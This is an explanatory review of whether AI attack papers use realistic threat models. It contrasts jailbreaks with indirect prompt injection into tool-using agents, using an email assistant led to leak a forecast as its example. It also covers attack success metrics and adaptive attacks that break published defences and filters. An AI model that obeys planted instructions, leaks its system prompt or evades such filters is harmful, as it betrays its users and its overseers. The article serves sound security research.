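# Are the threat models in AI attack papers realistic? From single-turn demonstrations to deployed systems with tools

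## What a threat model says, and how agents with tools are attacked

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and the system under attack. The term comes from computer security. An attack paper shows that someone can make an AI system misbehave, and its result holds for attackers and systems like the ones the researchers assumed. A chatbot that only answers questions requires fewer assumptions than an agent, because a person types and the model replies. Agents are language models run in a loop that lets them call software tools and act on the results. An agent may read its owner's mail, run commands and send messages, so an attack on it can pass through people and programs that the experiment did not include. Researchers disagree about how well published threat models match the agents in real use.

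### The parts of a threat model

Most researchers describe an attacker in three parts. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses goal, knowledge and capabilities, where knowledge is what the attacker can see and a capability is something the attacker can alter. For example, a person who has downloaded a model's weights may know everything about it and still have no way to change the input to somebody else's copy.

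The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for threat models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists four goals for attacks on generative systems: putting the system out of service, making its output serve the attacker's aims, extracting private information, and bypassing the owner's restrictions on use. Two of the attacker capabilities it lists matter most for agents: query access, which lets the attacker send the model inputs, and resource control, which lets the attacker change documents or web pages that the model will later take in. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's internals, to black-box access, which is limited to inputs and outputs.

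*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) treats the attacker's knowledge of the particular situation as a separate axis from knowledge of the model. This knowledge of the situation ranges from knowing the user's exact request and the names of the files involved to knowing only the general kind of target, such as an email assistant. An attacker can run an open-weight model at home and inspect every parameter, yet have no idea what anyone will ask their assistant to do.

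Calling an attacker "realistic" can hide an assumption about what the attacker knows. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses the word for an attacker with no knowledge, and "adaptive" for one who knows the whole agent system and its defences. But an attacker with no knowledge is not obviously the realistic case. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) points out that descriptions of common defences are public, so a real attacker may well know roughly how they work.

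The fourth part is the system itself, which attack papers often leave implicit. Grosse and colleagues observed that most academic work studied standalone models, while companies embed theirs in larger systems. Their evidence predates today's agents and concerns older attacks such as tampering with training data, so it supports the point about agents only by analogy. Still, the system matters for agents too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) studies an agent that decides alone whether to follow the links in incoming mail, so a single wrong verdict counts as a successful attack. If a person checked the verdict before any link was opened, the same model facing the same phishing email would be much less dangerous. The developer's standing instructions also matter, since they can direct the agent to favour caution or to be as helpful as possible. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*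 (2026) therefore treats the model as one component and traces the entire attack path through the system around it.

Hofer and colleagues give a complete threat model. They describe the system (an agent with tools and a legitimate task), the attacker's goal (specific unauthorised actions), the route (text in content that the attacker can write to), what the attacker knows, and the test for success. Writing these down lets readers disagree with any one of them.

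### How an agent works

The harness is the software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the model's input from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, facts about the environment, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The model doesn't run tools itself, so the harness executes the call, appends the output to the input, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives the user a final answer.

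Everything from the user's message to that final reply is one turn, which Bolin notes could contain hundreds of tool calls. In a single-turn test, the attacker supplies text once and the tester scores the model's next turn, which may be one sentence or a long string of actions.

The harness can check a tool call proposed by the model before executing it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) models this check as a gate that allows the call, holds it for human review or blocks it. It describes an agent as having five components: the model, the procedure that builds the model's input, the tools, the gate, and the environment in which the tools act. An experiment on a bare model specifies only the model.

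Those four vary a lot, even within one product. The sandbox Bolin describes covers only Codex's built-in shell tool. Tools the user adds from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. So two people running the same model in the same harness can have quite different tool wiring: which tools the agent has, with which credentials, and which data can flow from one to another.

Attackers exploit a weakness in the first step of the loop. As Hofer and colleagues explain, the harness joins instructions, request and tool outputs into one sequence of text, with only special markers to distinguish them. Nothing in the model's architecture keeps them separate. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that arrived as data. Agents also take in far more text from outside sources than chatbots do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to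 Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of dozens of tool outputs per task, any of which an outsider may have written.

### The user as attacker and the user as victim

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intent of the model's designer, typically to obtain content the model should refuse to produce. In a prompt injection, an attacker works against the intent of the user. The injection is indirect when a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for the user.

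The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and two years later Hofer and colleagues still describe the two as often conflated. *SoK* (2026) instead defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, but an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides somebody else's instructions. By that definition, a customer who talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor has performed an injection, even though the customer is the user. This makes sense for cataloguing techniques, but the attacker's position is a better guide to realism because it limits what the attacker can do, whichever technique they use.

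In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so there is no need to explain how the attacker's text reaches the model. The attacker also sees each reply and can try again with different wording. The doubtful assumptions are about whether the output adds anything to what the attacker could find elsewhere and who is harmed. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) notes that the victim of a jailbreak is often unclear.

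In an indirect injection, the victim is usually clear, but the attacker's access is harder to specify. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which covers both kinds of attack on production agents, calls the indirect attacker "a content publisher", who can edit one piece of untrusted content while the user's task stays fixed. A publisher does not choose the request and may never see the response. Threat models differ on how much the attacker can observe. In *IterInject* (2026), the attacker cannot see the user's instruction but may watch the agent's visible actions. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest in which they hid the assistant's output from contestants but told them which objectives each attempt had met. A stranger attacking a real mailbox may get neither kind of feedback, so a paper that assumes either should explain why.

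This difference also affects which defences work. Asking for the user's approval can stop an injection, since the user has every reason to refuse, but it is useless against a jailbreak because the user is the attacker.

Third parties can also attack an agent through channels other than the content it reads for the current task. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) adds the agent's stored memory, which may have been contaminated before the session began, and a "skill", a ready-made add-on that the attacker supplies. In each scenario, the attacker controls a single channel and cannot touch the model's parameters or the harness.

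### An email assistant and a stranger's message

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, read messages and send mail in her name. She asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message is from a stranger who has included, among ordinary sentences, instructions for the assistant to find the quarterly profit forecast in another email and send it to an outside address.

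In *Prompt injection* (2023), Willison described an assistant of this sort and observed that, by default, nothing stops it from following instructions in a message. Abdelnabi and colleagues later built a simulated one and had 839 registered participants write emails to attack it. An attack harms the office worker only if six conditions all hold.

1. The attacker can place the text. Email makes this easy, since anybody with her address can write to it. Editing a colleague's message or a file on the company's drive is another matter.
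2. The agent reads it. A summary of all new mail will take the message in. A question about one project may not, because the assistant's search must first rank the stranger's message among the relevant ones.
3. The model obeys, which means that it proposes the tool calls that the stranger wants, with the right recipient and the right content.
4. The tools permit the act. An assistant with no way to send mail cannot leak the forecast by mail, however obedient the model is. The forecast must also lie within its reach.
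5. Nothing blocks it: no filter on incoming text, no rule at the gate, no user who reads the outgoing message and cancels it.
6. The result serves the attacker. An empty email to the right address, or the right figure sent to a mistyped one, does not.

Attack papers differ in which links in the attack chain they test and which they assume. *IterInject* lets the attacker replace the content of a source the agent retrieves, so it assumes the first two links. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) assumes inside knowledge of the retrieval system and acknowledges that this is not typical of production search engines. The contest tested more of the chain than most papers do, and fewer than 1% of submissions in its main phase got through every stage.

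The links also affect one another. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the emails the defences caught had triggered the send tool more often than those they missed. Text that gets the model to act also tends to be easier for a filter to detect. A researcher who measures how often the model obeys one set of messages and how often another set evades the filter, then combines the two rates, will overstate the danger.

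The last link needs more care than it usually gets. Sending a message or changing a file may be exactly what the user asked for, so a count of such actions is a poor measure of attacks. *DefenseComposer* (2026) therefore records separately whether the attacker's exact objective came about, whether the user's task got done, and which calls changed anything outside the agent. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted text affected the run and the attacker's goal came about, which excludes the agent's ordinary mistakes. If the office worker tells her assistant to do whatever a message asks, she has arguably authorised the result. *AttriGuard* leaves out cases where the user has let outside content fully determine the action.

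### What an attack success rate counts

Attack papers usually give their main result as an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful. Readers can't interpret this rate without knowing what counted as an attempt and what counted as a success.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same model. The first method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival drew a single response. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Much of the gap between 89% and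 31% may therefore come from the difference in attempts, so it cannot establish which method is better.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded, which is often another language model. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, only because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. Hofer and colleagues avoid this problem by having a program inspect the simulated environment after each run, for example to check whether an email was sent.

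Even a perfect judge cannot measure a link that the test leaves out. If a tester pastes the stranger's message into the model's input and the model proposes to send the forecast in 60 of 100 runs, that 60% estimates the third link, given that the first two hold. With the same test result, the rate of harm by this route would be zero for an assistant with no send tool, but might be close to 60% for one with full mailbox access and no checks, provided it reads the stranger's message. Running the tools in a simulated mailbox also tests the fourth link, but with permissions the tester chose.

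### The dispute

Researchers agree that models sometimes follow planted instructions, but they disagree about how much of the rest of the attack chain a paper should be allowed to assume.

One view is that the papers' assumptions are too generous to the attacker. Grosse and colleagues concluded this about older attacks, and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same criticism of agent research that lets the attacker modify the environment at will. A second view is that generous assumptions are useful, especially for testing defences. Hofer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a designer should expect the enemy to know how the system works, and Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against the strongest attacker available. A third view is that no assumption about the attacker can replace testing the complete system. Zhao and colleagues argue that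 simulations may miss failures that depend on live accounts, saved state or the real effects of tools.

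## The view that attack papers grant the attacker too much

The complaint that attack papers favour the attacker is older than AI agents. It comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. In the classic demonstration, a researcher changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Most of the evidence for the complaint dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns programs that classify images, spam, malware or phishing pages, so it is out of date as a description of AI security. But researchers still use the more general argument that critics drew from it, which is that real attackers have easier options.

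### Toy games

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes this complaint about papers that propose defences. It calls the situations in those papers "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. In the usual game, the attacker receives a random input, may change it by no more than a small fixed amount, and wins if the classifier gets the changed version wrong. Researchers measure the change with a distance formula, such as the largest difference in any single pixel. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers.

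Most of the papers let the attacker see the training data, which few outsiders could do, but forbid things any outsider could do, such as choosing a different picture or drawing a line across the given one. So critics objected both that the papers grant the attacker too much and that no real attacker works under these rules.

To describe attackers who might exist, Gilmer and colleagues set out five ranges of action, from the tightest to the loosest.

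| Range of action | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed in ways no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, which must stay watchable |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A voicemail that gives hidden commands to a voice assistant |
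| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam that must still advertise, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

They asked anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a real system where the rules apply. They looked for a product or service where an attacker has to make changes that nobody can detect, and found none. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before someone notices. But if it fails, they can still try a crude one.

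The examples in other papers were not very realistic, because the attackers had better options. Researchers often imagined an attacker who makes small, carefully computed changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Another paper imagined a driver who alters a number plate to fool traffic cameras. A misreading would only send the photo to a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with a spray that spoils the photo.

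Gilmer and colleagues also showed that the usual rules can hide weaknesses. They tested the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they changed only the background pixels, leaving each digit legible, the defended model got every altered image wrong. They then drew a line at a random angle across each image, which required no knowledge of the model, and the model erred after a median of six tries. The defence had held against well-informed attackers with little freedom to change the image, but it failed against an uninformed attacker with more freedom.

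### What attackers were doing

Four years later, at a research seminar on the security of machine learning, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess." The discussions there led to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a group from universities and companies. A gradient, which an attacker can calculate from a model's internals, shows which small changes to an input will most increase the model's error. Many of the strongest published attacks rely on gradients.

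The group reviewed all 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and those three counted only expenses. None counted the skill or time of the people involved. Attack papers usually measured cost by the number of queries.

To see what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's deployed deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found that the attackers had used low-effort tricks known for decades, with no sign that they had used gradients.

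Apruzzese and colleagues' account of Facebook's spam detector explains why a spammer would struggle to run many published attacks. They describe four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach, so a researcher who attacks only the deep-learning model leaves out most of the system. The verdict also draws on several layers and comes with a delay, so a spammer may never learn which post led to the campaign's detection.

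The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams disguised phishing pages to get them past a black-box detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on domain knowledge. Of the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, which suggests that an attack needing few queries can still take a long time. The contest is slim evidence about attackers in general, since it rewarded low query counts and the result comes from only two teams, but it shows that people who know phishing can compete without techniques from machine-learning research.

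### What companies let outsiders reach

Grosse and colleagues approached the question from the defenders' side. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The 43 questions covered, among other things, whether outsiders could reach the training data, the model's parameters, its inputs and its outputs, and how many queries they could send. The researchers then compared the answers with the usual assumptions behind six kinds of attack:

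- poisoning, which corrupts training data to make the model worse;
- backdoors, which plant a trigger that later produces a chosen output;
- evasion, which uses adversarial examples;
- model stealing, which copies a model by querying it;
- membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data;
- attribute inference, which reveals other properties of that data.

Two assumptions proved too generous. One was the share of training data that the attacker can alter. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the data and three altered more. About 72% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. An attacker might still tamper with public data before a company collects it, but companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none. Shares of 10% to 30%, the range most papers studied, were the least common in practice.

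The other was the number of queries. In eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Fewer than 5% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Around 37% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit.

This mismatch matters less than it seems, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000. Grosse and colleagues found that about 29% of respondents' systems allowed at least 100 queries. An attack that needed fewer than 100 would reach another 16%. The papers' assumptions therefore limit how many systems an attack can reach, but they don't make the attack impossible. White-box evasion was feasible against about 4% of systems and black-box evasion against about 35%.

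The survey's main finding, that the conditions for all six attacks existed in at least some companies, is also evidence against the strongest versions of the complaint. The true exposure may be greater, because respondents could report only the access they knew about.

### The cost argument

Much of this criticism rests on one argument:

1. An attacker takes the cheapest route to a goal.
2. The attack in the paper costs more than some other route to the same goal.
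3. So attackers will not use it, and defenders should spend their money elsewhere.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this view to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or query it freely, and the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues' point that nobody has concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to get past one. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

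There is good evidence that attackers who work for profit watch their costs. In a 2015 talk summarised by Facebook (2015), Jonathan Gross, who managed engineers fighting spam and abuse, said that attackers abandon campaigns that stop paying. Facebook therefore raised the cost of spamming by making developer accounts harder to get, and cut the profit by working to detect spam sooner.

Other attackers do not weigh costs against gains in this way. People fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, and posted the results on Twitter, presumably for fun. At the other extreme, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that hostile states have the resources to pursue many routes against a government at once. An attacker's skills also matter, since the easiest route for a phishing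 expert may be a slow one for a machine-learning researcher, and vice versa.

The objection that real attackers have easier options than the paper's attack is convincing when the critic can name one. Raff and colleagues note that someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis could tamper with the scan so that a classifier misreads it, but would find it much easier to alter the medical record. Malware writers can buy or download "packers", which disguise a program's contents, so they don't need to optimise against a detector. Even the criminals who stole $77 million by fooling a Chinese tax office's face recognition used stolen photographs and deepfakes.

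The claim is mostly guesswork unless the critics name an alternative. If only three papers in 88 reported a cost in money, they have little to compare. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thought the expense lay in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not in computing an adversarial example. That supports the complaint that papers measure the wrong cost but weakens the idea that gradients themselves deter attackers. About half of the 88 papers also released their code, which saves the next user much of the research.

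The underlying weakness remains even when the attacker doesn't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without gradients would run much the same search using random changes.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only for now. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its ordinary security, the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". Each fix to another route makes the adversarial attack easier by comparison. Comparing attackers' effort is a sound way to decide what to defend first, but a poor reason to stop studying an attack. Raff and colleagues defend research on attacks as basic science and do not use the argument against it.

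### When a robust model is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to defenders, who also have budgets. Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily fool, can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model. They also report that robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and they work out when the protection is worth the extra mistakes.

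Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks just as well as it handles other inputs. The two models cost the same when

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

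The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's errors plus the cost of the attacks. The right side applies the robust model's higher error rate to both kinds of input. Solving for z gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs. The robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, even before counting the cost of the extra training. On this basis, they advise most companies against building a robust model.

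The advice depends heavily on the assumption that the costs are equal. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the same equation allows the robust model to lose almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one that a fraudster has moved abroad. Few companies know p, so the paper recommends checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand.

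Raff and colleagues also grade, by judgement rather than measurement, how realistic each type of attack on the average company is, given how much the attacker knows about the model. They rate evasion as realistic when the attacker has little or some knowledge of the model. They rate every white-box attack as impractical, because an attacker who knows everything about a company's model has usually broken into the company already and has easier ways to do damage.

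They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also discuss the antivirus program Cylance, which customers could take apart. Security researchers examined it, found the list it used to avoid false alarms, and added text from that list to malicious files, which the program then passed as harmless. Users can examine open-weight language models in a similar way.

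### What an empty record can prove

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. This may prove very little, because an attack gets into the database only if a victim notices it, works out how it happened and makes it public. A company whose detector missed an attack may not notice it at all.

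The phishing data have a similar gap. The researchers looked at pages the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confident a phishing page was harmless. An analyst also cannot easily tell from a finished page whether its maker computed a gradient or evaded the detector by chance.

An empty record is stronger evidence when a larger share of attacks gets reported. If each attack has a probability r of reaching the database, independently of the others, the chance that n attacks leave no entry is (1 − r)ⁿ. Nobody knows the true value of r, but if one attack in a thousand gets reported, a thousand attacks would leave the database empty about 37% of the time, and ten thousand would do so less than once in 10,000. An empty record is therefore decent evidence against heavy use but weak evidence against occasional use.

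Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which practitioners described both poisoning and evasion in the wild. Apruzzese and colleagues call the demand to prove that no such attack exists a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for an impossible proof. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### From classifiers to agents

Critics have since made the same complaint about research on language models. Red teams attack a system to help its owners defend it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers about red-teaming AI with 69 about red-teaming ordinary computer systems. None of the AI papers reported scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities before the attack, and none of the others reported exploiting an AI component. Sinha and colleagues particularly criticise research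 on jailbreaks, which they say often leaves the threat model implicit, ignores the possibility that the attacker could find the same material with a web search, and values small gains in attack success rate over any effect on the world. They don't object to speculative threat models, provided that researchers state them fully and ground them in reality.

The part of the older criticism about gradients mostly doesn't apply when the attacker writes in plain language. The stranger who emails an office worker's assistant and asks it to forward the profit forecast needs neither a copy of the model nor training in machine learning. This attack is much closer to the low-effort guessing that Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers than to the methods they criticised. The cost argument may even favour such an attack. An attempt is worth making when q × V > c, where q is the chance of success,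 V is what the forecast is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of exposure. An email costs very little, so a low q may be enough. The critics' point still holds if stealing the worker's password is even easier.

Planted text also meets Gilmer and colleagues' demand for a motivating example much more easily than invisible changes to photographs did. The attacker writes the message from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. The message only has to carry its instructions, unless the worker reads her own mail, in which case it must also not look suspicious to her. A paper that does not specify whether the worker or only the assistant reads the mail leaves out something important.

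The criticism still applies to papers in which the attacker uses a model's internals to compute a string of text that triggers the unwanted action. The attacker needs the target model's parameters, or a similar model that can be used to compute a string that also works on the target. Raff and colleagues cite image-recognition tests in which attacks that always succeeded with full knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge. That figure may not hold for language models, but it is a good reason to ask for the equivalent test.

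Grosse and colleagues' percentages do not apply well to agents built on language models, partly because the survey left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The percentages could be too high or too low for these agents. An attacker who cannot query a company's private fraud detector can often subscribe to the same commercial language model that an agent uses and practise on it without limit. But the agent's connections to its tools and its owner's requests may be as hidden from that attacker as Facebook's filter is from a spammer.

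The lesson about layers applies to agents with little change. A filter on incoming mail, a gate on outgoing messages and the lack of any reply to the attacker serve the same purpose as the upper layers at Facebook. Raff and colleagues' preference for changes outside the model applies too, since removing a send tool or requiring approval may be easier than training a model that never obeys planted text. But their equal-cost example is a poor guide for agents, because an agent's error may be a payment rather than just a wrong label.

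For the same reason, the argument that an attacker could find the same information through a web search is weaker when the target is an agent. Someone who wants a company's support agent to issue a refund cannot get the refund from a search engine.

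## The view that permissive threat models are useful

In a permissive threat model, the attacker has more knowledge, access or computing power than most real attackers have. Critics of these models ask whether anyone would carry out the attack, while researchers who defend them usually want to know whether a system could withstand it. The defenders have four reasons for assuming a strong attacker. First, secrets leak, so attackers may know more than the designer hopes. Second, a system that withstands a strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones. Third, defences that pass easy tests often fail harder ones. Fourth, access that seems far-fetched sometimes turns out to be freely available.

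### Secrecy as a defence

Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, is that designers should assume the enemy knows their system. The security of a cipher built this way depends only on its key, which is much easier to replace after a leak than the whole method.

Hofer and colleagues apply the principle to agents by assuming that the attacker knows the format of tool calls, the templates that structure the model's input, and the list of tools. Developers would struggle to hide much of this. Users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. *PSM* (2025), which proposes a defence against such leaks, describes existing defences as ad hoc and far from robust. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) assumes that the model may leak its prompt and uses a separate program to monitor incoming queries.

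Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped a defence called MELON. MELON runs the model a second time, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarise the tool outputs. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to planted text. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full information. Secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the defence still failed most of the time.

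The principle covers a system's design but not everything about its use. An office worker's requests to her email assistant are more like a key than a design, because they change daily and nobody publishes them. A paper that assumes the attacker knows her exact words needs to justify that assumption separately.

### When a generous test gives an upper bound

If a strong attacker succeeds 10% of the time, weaker attackers should succeed no more often. Researchers therefore often treat success rates from permissive tests as upper bounds, as the organisers of one public injection competition did, but this inference is sound only under certain conditions.

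Let R be the set of attacks that a real attacker could carry out and T the set that the test allows. Let S(R) and S(T) be the success rates of the best attack in each set against the same system. If R is a subset of T, then S(R) ≤ S(T). But testers don't observe S(T). They observe M, the success rate of the best attack they found, which may be lower. So M is an upper bound on the real attacker's success only if

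S(T) − M ≤ S(T) − S(R).

The left side is how much the testers missed in their search, and the right side is how much the generous setting helped the attacker. The left side can be larger if the search was weak.

In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a white-box attack guided by gradients succeeded 24.1% of the time. A black-box attack, in which another language model kept rewriting the planted text, succeeded 45.2% of the time. Anyone with white-box access could also run the black-box attack, so the best white-box attacker must succeed at least 45.2% of the time. The 24.1% is therefore not an upper bound on success, even for attackers with much less access. In a smaller comparison, choosing the changes at random worked about as well as using gradients.

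A better search can also break a model that a weaker search never broke. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents write text to make a model call an unrelated tool in 100 simulated tasks. When the attacking agents ran on any of three Gemini Flash models, they never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 tasks within 150 queries and in 34 with the full budget of 320.

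An attacker with a 3% chance of success on each task would fail on all 100 only about 5% of the time, so a score of zero suggests that the attacker's true success rate is below roughly 3%. But this calculation accounts only for luck with the same attacker, so the testers could not have used it to estimate how often a better one would succeed.

*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, draws a suitably limited conclusion from a failed search for attacks. It tested an attack that learns from its own successes, but for most combinations of model and defence the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper claims protection only against text that the attacker fixes in advance, and does not count the failed search as evidence of robustness against adaptive attacks, which attackers tailor to a particular defence.

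The bound also fails if the real attacker can do something that the test forbids, since R is no longer a subset of T. The line that Gilmer and colleagues drew across handwritten digits is an example. For agents, the missing option is often another channel. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats everything the agent reads except tool results as trustworthy, including its memory and tool descriptions. Even a thorough search for malicious tool results therefore reveals little about an attacker who contaminates the memory.

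Many tests are generous to the attacker in some respects and restrictive in others. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name at OpenAI to attack other models. It usually sees the user's latest message and can try its attacks on the target model, and sometimes it also sees everything the target did in response. The test leaves out the protections around the target, which Wallace and colleagues say makes success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. But GPT-Red can alter only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and the researchers acknowledge that humans may find kinds of attack that it misses.

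In this test, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. That is good evidence about attackers who have the same access and are no better at finding attacks, but weaker evidence about others, partly because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and the model may have learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. On attacks and scenarios kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the time. Those sets were harder because they included attacks selected for having worked before.

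### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Claiming that a defence works implies that it will stop attacks nobody has written yet, but researchers often test defences only on a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The defences gave the model extra instructions to keep it on task, trained it on known attacks, filtered suspicious text, or relied on a hidden check such as MELON's.

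The attacks all worked by trial and error, proposing some text, scoring the result and revising what worked. Three were automated, using gradients, reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model suggested changes. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The attack success rate against one specially trained model rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants as a group succeeded in all of them.

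Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. In attacks on filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real product need not reveal. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures cannot be used to rank the defences. One workable attack is still enough to refute a general claim of robustness. But as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence does not prove that it is robust.

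Later work examined how far these failures depended on the attacker's advantages. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call the earlier study a valuable worst-case test but object that its use of human help makes it hard to repeat. Their own attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. It learns only how often its text succeeds, and it gets six rounds of revision. This was still enough to defeat several filters on an agent running GPT-4o-mini:

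| Filter | Success of fixed attack | Success after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

PIGuard had failed 71% of the time in Nasr and colleagues' test. The two set-ups differ too much to show how much the attacker's extra advantages helped, but the filter's weakness didn't depend on them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar pattern on Qwen3-4B, where the success rate of the best attack, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed text to 41.8% with adaptive attacks.

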